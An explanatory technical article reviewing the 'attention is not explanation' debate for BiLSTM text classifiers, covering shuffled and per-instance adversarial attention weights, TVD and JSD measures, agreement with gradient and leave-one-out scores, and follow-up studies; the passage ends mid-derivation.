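# Shuffled and adversarial attention weights in text classifiers, and the reply that a trained model must produce them

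## Attention in recurrent text classifiers and the claim under test

Attention is a neural network component that takes a weighted average of several vectors, using weights the network computes for each input. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced additive attention for translation, so that a network could draw on different words of the source sentence for each word it produced. Other researchers then added attention to text classifiers, networks that sort texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Each word receives a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to one, which makes them easy to display. Many researchers took the weights as an explanation of the prediction, with the most heavily weighted words being responsible for it.

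In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested and rejected the view that attention weights explain a model's predictions, in large part because shuffling a trained classifier's attention weights often hardly changed its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the altered weights did not come from a trained model. In their survey *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) trace a large literature back to this exchange.

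### From words to a prediction

Wiegreffe and Pinter rebuilt the classifier that Jain and Wallace had used, with the same settings, so one description covers both papers.

The input is a sequence of T words. The classifier looks each word up in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every word in the vocabulary. In Jain and Wallace's main set-up, each embedding has 300 numbers, and their starting values come from embeddings that others had trained on large collections of text.

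A recurrent encoder then works through the embeddings in order. The encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries two vectors along the text: a memory c_t and a hidden state h_t. At position t it computes a candidate memory ĉ_t from the current embedding and the previous hidden state. From the same two ingredients it computes three "gates", vectors with entries between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t controls how much of the old memory survives, the input gate i_t how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o_t how much of the result appears in the hidden state. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, write the update as

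c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ ĉ_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, adds a second LSTM that runs from the last word to the first, and joins the two hidden states at each position into one longer vector. From here on h_t means that joined vector.

The hidden state h_t sits at word t but also carries information about the words around it. In "not a good film", the hidden state at "good" can carry the "not". Bahdanau and colleagues wanted this for translation, and noted that each joined state summarises the words on both sides of its position, with most emphasis on the near neighbours, because recurrent networks represent recent inputs best.

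Next the classifier gives each position a score s_t and turns the scores into attention weights α_t:

s_t = vᵀ tanh(W h_t + b)

α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Training sets the matrix W and the vectors b and v. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a three-word text become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives this additive form for tasks with a single input text. The general form adds a term inside the tanh for a query, a vector that represents something else the network must take into account, such as a question about the text. A plain classifier has no query, so the score at each position depends only on the hidden state there. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022)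 calls this attention "query-less". Jain and Wallace also tried scaled dot-product attention, whose score is h_t · Q / √m for a query Q and hidden states of length m, and got generally comparable results.

The last two steps are short. The classifier averages the hidden states by their weights and passes the average to an output layer:

h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t

ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

Here θ is a learned vector, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ŷ is the predicted probability of the positive class. Training adjusts all the parameters together so that ŷ matches the labels. The training objective has no term for how the attention weights look to a person who inspects them.

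For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained an averaging encoder. It replaces the BiLSTM with a single layer that transforms each word's embedding separately, so h_t contains no information about neighbouring words. The attention and output layers stay the same.

### The weights as an explanation

A heatmap shows the text with each word shaded by its attention weight. Jain and Wallace open with one for a hostile film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier outputs 0.01, a confident negative, and the shading falls heavily on "waste". A reader will naturally conclude that "waste" produced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision, and such claims can be tested. But reading the shading as the weight of a word is already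 slightly inaccurate, because the weight applies to a hidden state that may hold information from anywhere in the review.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces its readers. If attention is implausible, we learn little about whether it is faithful. On a set of Yelp reviews, Mohankumar and colleagues found that a plain LSTM classifier placed 28.6% of its attention on punctuation marks, which made up 11.0% of the tokens. A heatmap that highlights full stops looks implausible, but if the hidden state at the full stop holds a summary of the sentence, the heatmap may still point to a vector that mattered.

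Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions faithfully, its weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Different weights should also produce a correspondingly different prediction, since a heatmap that highlights other words gives a different explanation of the model's decision. The film review does not meet this second condition. They found weights concentrated on the word "was" that leave the output at 0.01, and argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for it.

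### Measuring a change in prediction and a change in attention

Saying that a prediction "hardly moved" while the attention weights changed "a great deal" requires one measure of distance between predictions and another between sets of attention weights. Both papers use the same two measures.

Total variation distance (TVD) compares predictions. For two predicted distributions p and q over the possible labels,

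TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

Suppose a classifier gives a review probabilities of 0.99 for negative and 0.01 for positive, then 0.95 and 0.05 when its attention weights are altered. Each probability has moved by 0.04, so the TVD is ½ (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. With two labels, TVD equals the size of the change in either label's probability. It ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares attention distributions. It measures how far each of two distributions, α and β, lies from their midpoint m = (α + β)/2:

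JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m), where KL(α ‖ m) = Σ_t α_t ln(α_t / m_t)

If a two-word text has weights (0.8, 0.2) in one case and (0.2, 0.8) in the other, the midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). The first KL term is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.193. The second is the same by symmetry, so the JSD, which is the average of the two, is also about 0.193.

JSD cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, however long the text is. Since m_t is half of α_t plus half of β_t, and β_t cannot be negative, m_t is at least half of α_t. The ratio α_t / m_t is therefore at most 2, and its logarithm at most ln 2. KL(α ‖ m) averages these logarithms using the weights α_t, which sum to one, so it cannot exceed ln 2. The same limit applies to KL(β ‖ m), and therefore to JSD, which is the average of the two. JSD reaches ln 2 only when no position has weight in both distributions, as when one puts all its weight on "waste"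 and the other on "was". A JSD of 0.6 or more in these experiments is therefore close to the maximum.

### The texts

The two papers share six two-class datasets, split into the same training and test texts. Length is in tokens, which are words and punctuation marks.

| Dataset | Task | Average length | Training texts (first class / second class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Film-review sentences: negative or positive | 19 | 3,034 / 3,321 |
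| IMDb | Whole film reviews: negative or positive | 179 | 12,500 / 12,500 |
| AG News | News articles: world or business | 36 | 30,000 / 30,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Online posts: baseball or hockey | 115 | 716 / 710 |
| Diabetes | Hospital discharge summaries: without or with a diabetes code | 1,858 | 6,381 / 1,353 |
| Anemia | Hospital discharge summaries: acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 | 1,847 / 3,251 |

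The BiLSTM performs well on all the datasets. Jain and Wallace report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, between 0.79 on Diabetes and 0.96 on AG News. The datasets differ a great deal in text length and class balance. The attention layer spreads its weight over about 19 positions in an SST sentence and around two thousand in a discharge summary. Fewer than one in five Diabetes texts are positive.

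Jain and Wallace used a seventh classification dataset, of tweets that may mention adverse drug reactions. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped it because some of the tweets were no longer online. Only Jain and Wallace covered tasks with a query. For question answering, they used CNN news articles and three tasks from bAbI, a collection of simple artificial stories. For natural language inference, they used SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

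### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other ways of scoring words. The gradient score of a word is how much the output changes for a very small change in that word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the TVD between the prediction for the full text and the prediction for the text without that word. For every test text, they ranked the words by attention and by each of these scores, then used Kendall's τ to compare the attention ranking with the other two. Kendall's τ is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

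For the BiLSTM, the mean τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on IMDb and between 0.38 and 0.40 on SST. On 20 Newsgroups it was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The mean τ between attention and leave-one-out scores was lower on IMDb and SST, at about 0.30 and 0.34. With the averaging encoder, the mean τ between attention and gradients was higher, at about 0.65 on IMDb and 0.69 on SST.

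A line of calculus explains much of this gap. With the weights fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to word t's input x_t is

∂ŷ/∂x_t = ŷ(1 − ŷ) Σ_s α_s θ · (∂h_s/∂x_t)

In the averaging encoder, word t affects only its own hidden state, so every term of the sum vanishes except the one with s = t. The attention weight α_t is therefore a direct factor in the word's gradient score, which makes some agreement between the two automatic. In a BiLSTM, the word reaches the output through all the hidden states, each with its own weight, so it can matter a lot even if the weight at its own position is tiny. Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble comes from computing attention over hidden states that every word may influence and then displaying it over the original words.

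The low figures may overstate the disagreement, because Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including pairs of unimportant words. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with a seven-word sentence, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two measures give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80, and score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, in exactly opposite orders. The six pairs that include "great" agree and the other fifteen disagree, so τ is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks, is 0.99.

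Jain and Wallace knew of this problem. They argued that noise from unimportant words should lower every τ alike, yet gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. This is a fair reply, but it supports the ordering of the figures more than their size. When Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation on a plain LSTM, attention and gradients correlated at 0.80 on IMDb and 0.71 on SST, neither of which is weak. But Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's correlation, with more recent importance measures, and report results similar to those from τ. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and neither settles the matter because the encoders and the importance measures both differ.

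Attention's low agreement with other importance measures is poor evidence that attention in particular is at fault if those measures also disagree with one another. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on the same kind of BiLSTM with five newer measures. Attention had a mean τ of 0.18 with these measures, which had a mean of only 0.43 with one another, even though the calculation covered tasks where a BiLSTM is fairly easy to explain. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, the measures' mean agreement with one another dropped to 0.11. Neely, Schouten and colleagues advised other researchers to stop judging explanations by agreement. Jain and Wallace had themselves declined to treat gradients as the truth about a model, and they conceded that how strong the correlation "should" be is subjective.

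None of this was in dispute in 2019. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the agreement experiments convincing, but they objected to the experiments in which Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights.

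## Shuffling the attention weights of a trained classifier

Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights in two ways, the simpler of which was to shuffle them. They took the weights that a trained classifier had computed for a text, randomly reassigned them to the words, and measured how much the prediction changed. The new weights are random, so if the prediction barely changes under most shuffles, this is not because someone searched for weights that would preserve it.

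### The procedure

For each test text, the trained classifier first computes its hidden states h_1, …, h_T, its attention weights α_1, …, α_T and its prediction ŷ as usual. Four steps then run 100 times:

1. Draw a random reordering π of the T positions, and give position t the weight α_π(t).
2. Average the original hidden states with the reordered weights: h_π = Σ_t α_π(t) h_t.
3. Pass h_π to the original output layer, which returns a new prediction ŷ_π.
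4. Record TVD(ŷ_π, ŷ).

The result for the text is the median of the 100 distances. The encoder does not run again and no parameter changes, so any change in the prediction comes only from the reordering. A sample of 100 is large enough because, about 95% of the time, its median will lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distances from all possible shuffles.

A shuffle preserves the set of weights, so attention stays exactly as concentrated as before. But it breaks the link between weights and positions, which is what people read in a heatmap. If a 19-word sentence, the average length in SST, has one weight of 0.8 and eighteen small ones, the 0.8 returns to its original word in only about five shuffles out of 100. When it lands on a different word and the small weights are all equal, the JSD between the old and new weights is about 0.50, against a maximum of 0.69. The median therefore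 describes a text whose heatmap has changed drastically.

Shuffling nearly equal weights changes almost nothing, so a small change after shuffling is evidence about attention only if the original weights were uneven. Jain and Wallace therefore sorted texts into four groups by their largest weight, from below 0.25 to 0.75 or more, and plotted the median changes for each group separately. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, produced the extreme case by accident. With their software's default starting values, training always drove their dot-product attention to uniform weights, and F1 then stayed constant whatever they did to the weights. The problem disappeared when they drew the starting values from a wider distribution.

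Over all shuffles, each position receives each weight equally often, so the average of h_π is the mean of the hidden states, the same vector that equal weights would give. The values of h_π for individual shuffles vary around that mean, and they vary more when the weights are more concentrated. If one position holds all the weight, h_π is the hidden state at a random position. For a text with one dominant weight, the experiment therefore comes close to testing whether the classifier would give the same answer if it saw the hidden state at a randomly chosen word and little else.

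### What happens to individual texts

For the hostile film review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006. The classifier had given the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, so at least half of the shuffles left that probability between 0.004 and 0.016. Jain and Wallace found many texts like this, where some word had a large weight but the median change was close to zero. They wrote that shuffling "often induces only minimal changes in output", and considered this even more striking than their results from searching for altered weights.

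Other researchers saw the same thing in classifiers they trained themselves. Vashishth and colleagues also took the median over 100 shuffles, and on tasks with a single input text they found small changes even where the largest weight was above 0.75. Mohankumar and colleagues found little change in the output of plain LSTM classifiers. They attributed this to the hidden states of a text being very similar to one another.

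Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words in a review were relevant to the classifier's prediction. The annotators saw a mix of 100 IMDb reviews with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. With the original weights, the classifier was right on 91% of the reviews, and the annotators found the top words relevant in 84%. With shuffled weights, the classifier was still right on 84%, but the annotators found the top words relevant in only 12%. In 74.5% of the reviews with shuffled weights, the classifier was right even though the top words were judged irrelevant.

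Jain and Wallace reported one clear exception. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal when the classifier predicted that a patient had diabetes, but much less when it predicted no diabetes. They conjectured that a few words in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, and that the predicted probability drops when attention moves off them.

The length of the summaries makes this plausible. Suppose a summary of average length, 1,858 tokens, contains three such words. Each shuffle has about a 0.16% chance of putting the largest weight on one of them, so the chance that none of the 100 shuffles does is 85%. The median therefore reflects what the classifier predicts when its attention misses the evidence. A summary with no sign of diabetes contains no such evidence, so shuffling only moves weight from one uninformative word to another.

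Jain and Wallace called this behaviour intuitive, and the exception rather than the rule. It is also a useful control, because it shows that shuffling can produce large changes in this kind of classifier's output when the evidence sits in a few places, so the small changes elsewhere are not built into the method. But it raises a doubt about what a small change means. If the classifier answers "no diabetes" whenever it finds no evidence of diabetes, no particular words are responsible for that answer, and we would not expect the position of the weights to matter. The heatmap for such a summary is still misleading because it highlights some words as evidence when there is none, which is a different fault from highlighting the wrong evidence.

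Question answering on CNN articles is another exception, though Jain and Wallace plotted the result without discussing it. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out in a footnote that random shuffling tended to change the scores on this task, the most open-ended of the set. The classifier has to pick one of the people, places or organisations named in the article, so it has many possible answers, while a sentiment classifier has two. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as a sign that the small changes on other tasks are partly due to the simplicity of two-class tasks, in which the whole prediction is a single number.

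### Losses over a whole dataset

Tutek and Šnajder measured how much a classifier's F1 falls when its attention weights are shuffled at test time, which a median per text does not measure. They trained the same kind of single-layer BiLSTM on the same six datasets, with slightly larger hidden states. Their paper is mainly about modified training methods, but the figures below are for the unmodified classifier, which they included for comparison. The figures are averages over five training runs, in points out of 100.

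| Dataset | F1 with trained weights (additive attention) | F1 lost by shuffling (additive) | F1 lost by shuffling (dot-product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 36.8 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 22.9 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 14.4 |

On Diabetes, every alteration Tutek and Šnajder tried reduced F1 to 0. These losses are larger than one would expect if the classifier's predictions hardly moved. They noted that losses were larger on datasets with longer texts, and the additive column roughly follows that order.

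The two sets of results are compatible, partly because a text's median change can be near zero even when almost half of the shuffles change the prediction a lot. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 texts, 65 out of 100 shuffles move the prediction by less than 0.01 and the other 35 reverse it. Every text then has a median change below 0.01, but if each text receives a single random shuffle, about 350 will get the opposite label. Real texts will vary, and even if many have a median near zero, others can have large medians, as the positive Diabetes cases do.

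F1 also differs from TVD in that it depends only on which side of the 0.5 threshold each prediction falls. A shuffle that moves a prediction from 0.52 to 0.49 changes the label with a TVD of 0.03, while one that moves a prediction from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the label unchanged with a TVD of 0.39. F1 can therefore fall because of small changes in uncertain predictions, or remain stable despite large changes in confident ones.

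Then there is the formula for F1 itself. With TP for positive texts that the classifier labels correctly, FP for negative texts that it labels positive, and FN for positive texts that it misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 does not count correctly labelled negative texts. The Diabetes test set has 1,295 negative summaries and 319 positive ones. If shuffling makes the classifier label every summary negative, there are no true positives and F1 is 0, but accuracy is still 80%. With its attention intact, the plain LSTM that Mohankumar and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 92%. A fall in F1 from 0.79, the figure Jain and Wallace reported, to 0 would therefore correspond to a fall in accuracy of about 12 percentage points. Most predictions would keep their label, but the classifier would be useless for finding diabetes.

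On IMDb the classes are almost equal in size, and converting the drop in F1 to errors gives a less dramatic result. If the trained classifier's errors are split evenly between the two classes, a drop in F1 from 88.3 to 74.9 means from about 11 additional errors per hundred reviews, if all the new errors are positive reviews labelled negative, to about 18, if they are all negative reviews labelled positive.

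The claim that predictions are unchanged is nearly true for SST and AG News. It holds for the typical IMDb review but not for a sizeable minority, and it is false for positive Diabetes cases. These figures are consistent with Jain and Wallace's wording, which includes "often", but they contradict the stronger claim that shuffling attention does no harm to a trained text classifier.

The harm from shuffling also varies between repetitions of the experiment. Vashishth and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of their additive-attention classifier by only 0.9 points on AG News, 1.7 on SST and 5.1 on IMDb. Tutek and Šnajder measured F1 instead, but that is unlikely to explain their larger loss on IMDb, which implies at least twice as many new errors. Their preliminary experiments with deeper encoders suggest that details of the model matter a great deal. With three LSTM layers instead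 of one, the loss shrank from 13.4 points to 1.4 on IMDb and from 14.1 to zero on 20 Newsgroups, though they warned that these results were far from conclusive. Still, to find out whether a given classifier depends on the placement of its attention weights, it is safer to shuffle that classifier's own weights, because a figure from a similar one may be badly off.

Tutek and Šnajder count large losses in favor of attention, because if few rearrangements of the weights keep the prediction, fewer rival heatmaps fit it equally well. This seems right, and by this standard the weights on Anemia are more informative than those on SST. But a large loss shows only that it matters which hidden states receive the weight. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at a word may carry information from elsewhere in the text, so the loss does not show that the highlighted word itself mattered.

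### Removing weights, and tasks with two texts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of shuffling them. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the output layer on the same hidden states. Their classifiers sorted texts into five or ten classes. In the main design, one attention layer weighted the words within each sentence and a second weighted the sentences, typically ten or fewer. They altered only the second. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, and in the exceptions the two weights tended to be close in size. On each of the four datasets, 84% to 90% of the texts kept their label whichever of the two weights was removed. In 8% to 12%, removing the largest weight changed the label and removing the random one did not. One explanation for some of the unchanged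 labels is that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing weights, largest first, until the label changed. In networks with a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer over hundreds of words, they often had to remove a large share of the weights. They also tried removing weights in order of gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. For every model with an encoder, the number of texts whose label changed sooner in gradient order was at least 1.6 times the number whose label changed sooner in attention order.

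Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling lowers accuracy far more when the task involves two texts. Accuracy fell by 41.0 points on SNLI, from 75.7% to 34.7%, and by 27.6 points on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, from 61.1% to 33.5%. Both tasks have three possible answers, so the shuffled classifier did about as well as guessing. Accuracy on CNN question answering fell from 63.4% to 8.6%, and on the three bAbI tasks it fell by 67 to 68 points. They argued that with a single text the weights act only as a gate on each hidden state, whereas with two texts they also depend on the other text. The drop is less surprising given how their basic two-text classifier works. It takes a weighted average of one text's hidden states and passes only that average to the output layer. The other text enters only as the query from which the network computes the weights, so shuffling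 them removes the question's only influence on the answer. The losses prove that the prediction depends on information in the weights, but a classifier built this way would suffer them whether or not its heatmaps picked out the words a reader would call the reason for the answer.

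## Searching for the most different weights that keep the prediction

A hundred random shuffles can miss an alternative heatmap that very few rearrangements would produce, and a shuffle can only reuse the weights the classifier computed. Jain and Wallace therefore also searched for attention weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the prediction almost unchanged. They called these weights adversarial attention. "Per-instance adversary" is a more precise name, because they ran the search independently for each text.

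### The optimisation problem

Take one text, with its hidden states, its original attention weights α and its prediction ŷ. The search looks for k new attention distributions over the same positions, β^(1), …, β^(k). Write ŷ^(i) for the prediction that the output layer gives when β^(i) replaces α. The problem is to

maximise f = Σ_i JSD(β^(i), α) + 1/(k(k−1)) · Σ_(i<j) JSD(β^(i), β^(j))

subject to TVD(ŷ^(i), ŷ) ≤ ε for every i.

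The sum over i rewards distance between each new distribution and the original weights. The sum over pairs does the same for distance among the new distributions, so that the search does not return the same answer k times. This second reward is weak. Each of the k(k−1)/2 pairs has a JSD of at most 0.69, so after the division the pairs together add at most 0.35 to f, while each of the k distributions can add as much as 0.69 for its distance from the original weights.

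The constraint keeps every prediction within ε of the original. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification, so if the model's original output for a review is 0.01, the new output must stay between 0 and 0.02. For question answering they set it to 0.05, because small changes add up when there are many possible answers. If 50 candidate answers each gain or lose 0.002 in probability, the TVD is ½ × 50 × 0.002 = 0.05. With two labels, the same change in each gives a TVD of 0.002.

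Adam, a standard method for training neural networks by following gradients, does not handle a hard limit like this one directly. Jain and Wallace therefore replaced the limit with a penalty for exceeding it, with a weight λ of 500. The objective that makes sense is

maximise f − (λ/k) · Σ_i max(0, TVD(ŷ^(i), ŷ) − ε)

The penalty is zero while a prediction stays within ε and grows in proportion to any excess. With k = 5, a distribution that moves the prediction 0.01 beyond ε loses 1 point, more than the 0.83 it could gain from all its distance terms. A smaller excess can still raise the total score, so the search needs a final check that each prediction is within ε.

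Both the conference and revised versions of Jain and Wallace's paper have a plus sign in front of the penalty. They cannot have run the search that way, because with a plus sign and k = 5, a distribution that changed the prediction by 0.5 would gain 49 points, and the search would favour weights that overturn the prediction. Perhaps the sign comes from code that minimises the penalty minus f, which is equivalent to maximising f minus the penalty.

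### One figure per text

Jain and Wallace replace the original weights with each distribution the optimiser returns, as they did with the shuffled weights, and record the TVD between the new prediction and ŷ and the JSD between the new weights and α. They discard every distribution whose TVD exceeds ε and report the largest JSD among the rest, which they call the ε-max JSD. Suppose the search returns three distributions with JSDs of 0.68, 0.61 and 0.40 and TVDs of 0.013, 0.008 and 0.002. If ε is 0.01, they discard the first and the ε-max JSD is 0.61. If every TVD exceeds ε, the ε-max JSD is 0.

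If an adversary empties some positions completely, moves their combined share s of the total weight to positions that had none, and leaves the rest in place, the JSD is s × ln 2. If the positions that lose weight keep some of it, the JSD is lower for the same share moved. For example, moving half the weight away from a word that held all of it gives a JSD of about 0.22, not 0.35. An ε-max JSD of 0.60 therefore means that at least about 87% of the attention has moved.

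Jain and Wallace proposed the ε-max JSD as a possible measure of how reliably attention explains a particular prediction. A high value proves that very different weights can give the same prediction, because the search has found them. A low value is less conclusive, since it may mean either that no such weights exist or that the optimiser failed to find them.

### The film review

The search produced the altered heatmap for the hostile film review by moving attention from "waste" to "was". The word "was" occurs in "i was asking myself" and "if there was anything worth", and neither occurrence expresses an opinion by itself. Yet the output stays at 0.01. This is possible because the hidden state at "was" may also represent other words, and because different weighted averages of the hidden states can lead to the same output.

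Shuffling the weights also barely changed this review's output (a median change of 0.006 over 100 shuffles), so different weights that keep the prediction are not rare and can be found without an optimiser. The search adds a specific alternative heatmap that a reader can compare with the original, which the median does not provide. The original weights also agree only weakly with the gradient scores for this review (Kendall's τ = 0.29).

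Jain and Wallace give eight more pairs of heatmaps, each from a different dataset, and the outputs differ by between 0.001 and 0.006. In the bAbI pair, the story says that John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that in the question-answering examples the adversary picks another occurrence of the correct word, which here means moving attention from one "garden" to the other. JSD compares positions, so it treats the two occurrences as entirely different, although a reader would get the same answer from either heatmap.

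This also helps to explain how adversarial weights can exist for question answering on CNN articles even though shuffling the weights tends to change the scores. The articles average 761 tokens, so a random shuffle will seldom put the largest weight on another mention of the right person or place, but an optimiser can find that mention by following the gradient.

### Results across datasets

On most datasets, many of the ε-max JSD values are close to the maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace conclude that very different attention weights would often give essentially the same output. Tutek and Šnajder describe the finding as consistent across multiple tasks. The positive Diabetes summaries are again the exception and have low values, while the negative ones have high values. Wiegreffe and Pinter replicated the search on SST and Diabetes, and they too describe the Diabetes results as highly divergent.

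A JSD near the maximum means less when the original attention was flat. Suppose a classifier spreads its attention equally over all the words in a text. An adversary that puts all the attention on one word has a JSD of 0.59 for a 19-word sentence and 0.68 for a 179-word review. But the original weights favored no word, so the adversary does not contradict any claim about which word mattered.

Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the ε-max JSD against the largest original weight, with the texts in the same four groups as for shuffling. The plots show only a weak tendency for strongly peaked attention to be harder to replace. In every dataset, many texts have a large original weight and a very different adversary that keeps the prediction. If a classifier puts 0.8 of its weight on one word, an adversary close to the ceiling has to take nearly all of it away, and the hidden state at that word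 then contributes almost nothing to the average. Heatmaps seem most informative for texts with such peaked attention, since one or two words stand out, but Jain and Wallace judged that it would be misleading to present those words as primarily responsible for the prediction.

The search maximises distance from the original weights, regardless of which words are relevant to the task. Tutek and Šnajder distinguish between alternative weights that still fall on words a human reader would consider relevant and those that fall mostly on irrelevant words. One of the SST sentences that Jain and Wallace show calls a film "meandering", "inarticulate" and "disappointing". Moving all the attention from one of these adjectives to another would give the maximum JSD, and both heatmaps would make sense, but moving it to an irrelevant word such as "the" would give the same JSD.

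Tutek and Šnajder raised this difficulty about a later experiment that uses the same measure. They argued that without knowing which explanations are plausible for a dataset, nobody can tell from a high JSD whether the new weights are a reasonable alternative or an absurd one. The same is true here, because the histograms show that alternative heatmaps are common, but not how many of them resemble the one that highlights "was". Someone would have to read the heatmaps to find out, much as Vashishth and colleagues had annotators do for shuffled weights.

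### Other encoders

The adversary in the film review example depends on an encoder that carries information from one word's position to another's. With the averaging encoder, the hidden state at "was" is the same in every review, so a classifier could return 0.01 with all its attention on "was" only if it treated the word itself as strong evidence of a bad film. An adversary could still shift attention between several negative words, or find a mixture of words that happens to give the same output, but it would have fewer options.

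Jain and Wallace wrote that attention over simple feedforward encoders such as this one behaves better, both in its agreement with other importance measures and in its response to altered weights. They gave numbers for the agreement. For the search, the conference version plots results for a convolutional encoder and the BiLSTM on SST, Diabetes and SNLI, and they discuss the two without distinguishing between them. Each hidden state in the convolutional encoder depends on a window of at most seven words, so this encoder falls between the BiLSTM and the averaging encoder. In the film review, "waste" comes ten words after the nearest "was", so a convolutional classifier could not carry information about "waste" to the hidden state at "was", though it might have other adversarial weights for the same review.

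Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, measured the contrast between encoders in a different experiment. They trained a second classifier to imitate the first one's predictions while attending elsewhere, and gave the two aims equal weight instead of holding the prediction within ε. On IMDb, the second classifier reached an average JSD of about 0.69 with either kind of encoder, but the predicted probability changed by about 0.08 on average with an LSTM and about 0.38 with an encoder that transforms each word separately. (Their TVD counts only one of the two labels, so the printed values are half these.) The direction agrees with Jain and Wallace's statement. The size of the gap may differ in the per-instance search, however, because that search can only use the hidden states the original encoder produced, while the second LSTM could learn to store information at new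 positions.

### From equal predictions to "not explanation"

Jain and Wallace's argument from these results can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, then moving the attention to very different words should change the prediction correspondingly.
2. For many texts, there are weights that fall on very different words and leave the prediction within ε of the original.
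3. Therefore, for those texts, the attention weights do not faithfully explain the prediction.

The search supports the claim that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Jain and Wallace also assume that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, changing them must change the prediction. They present this as an intuitive property.

They also argue that if focusing attention on "waste" yields the same output as focusing it on "was", the two heatmaps are equally plausible explanations of that output. But the two words cannot both be responsible, and nothing in the output gives reason to prefer one over the other, so a reader who sees only the original heatmap has no good reason to conclude that "waste" produced the output.

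"Plausible" here means that both sets of weights are equally good candidates for the explanation, not that a reader would find both convincing. Few readers would believe that "was" condemned the film. Jain and Wallace formalize this idea by treating the output layer as a function of two inputs, the hidden states and the attention weights. They then define how likely a set of weights is to generate a given output as inversely proportional to the TVD between that output and the one the weights produce. By this definition, two sets of weights that produce the same output are equally likely to have generated it. The definition does not involve the attention layer that computed the original weights.

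In the conference version of their paper, Jain and Wallace say that if alternative weights leave the output unchanged, the original weights do not provide a *unique* explanation, because attention to other words could have led to the same result. The revised version replaces this with a stronger claim, that it is then hard to argue that the original weights provide a meaningful explanation at all. Moving from "not unique" to "not meaningful" requires assuming that an explanation explains nothing if others are equally good.

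Wiegreffe and Pinter read the argument as a demand for exclusivity, meaning that attention can explain a prediction only if no other attention weights would have produced it. Four years later, Jain and Wiegreffe framed the question as one of uniqueness in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). They concluded from the 2019 experiments that attention distributions "do not uniquely characterize why a model made a given prediction", which is closer to the conference version than to the paper's title.

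## Why many weightings give the same prediction

Simple arithmetic explains the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found. Once the encoder has run, the output layer in effect turns each hidden state into a single number, and the attention weights average those numbers. Many sets of weights give the same average, and how much those sets can differ depends largely on how similar the numbers are.

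### The prediction as a weighted average

Let z be the output layer's value just before the sigmoid, θ · h_α. Multiplication by θ is linear, so it can be moved inside the sum:

z = θ · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t) = Σ_t α_t z_t, where z_t = θ · h_t

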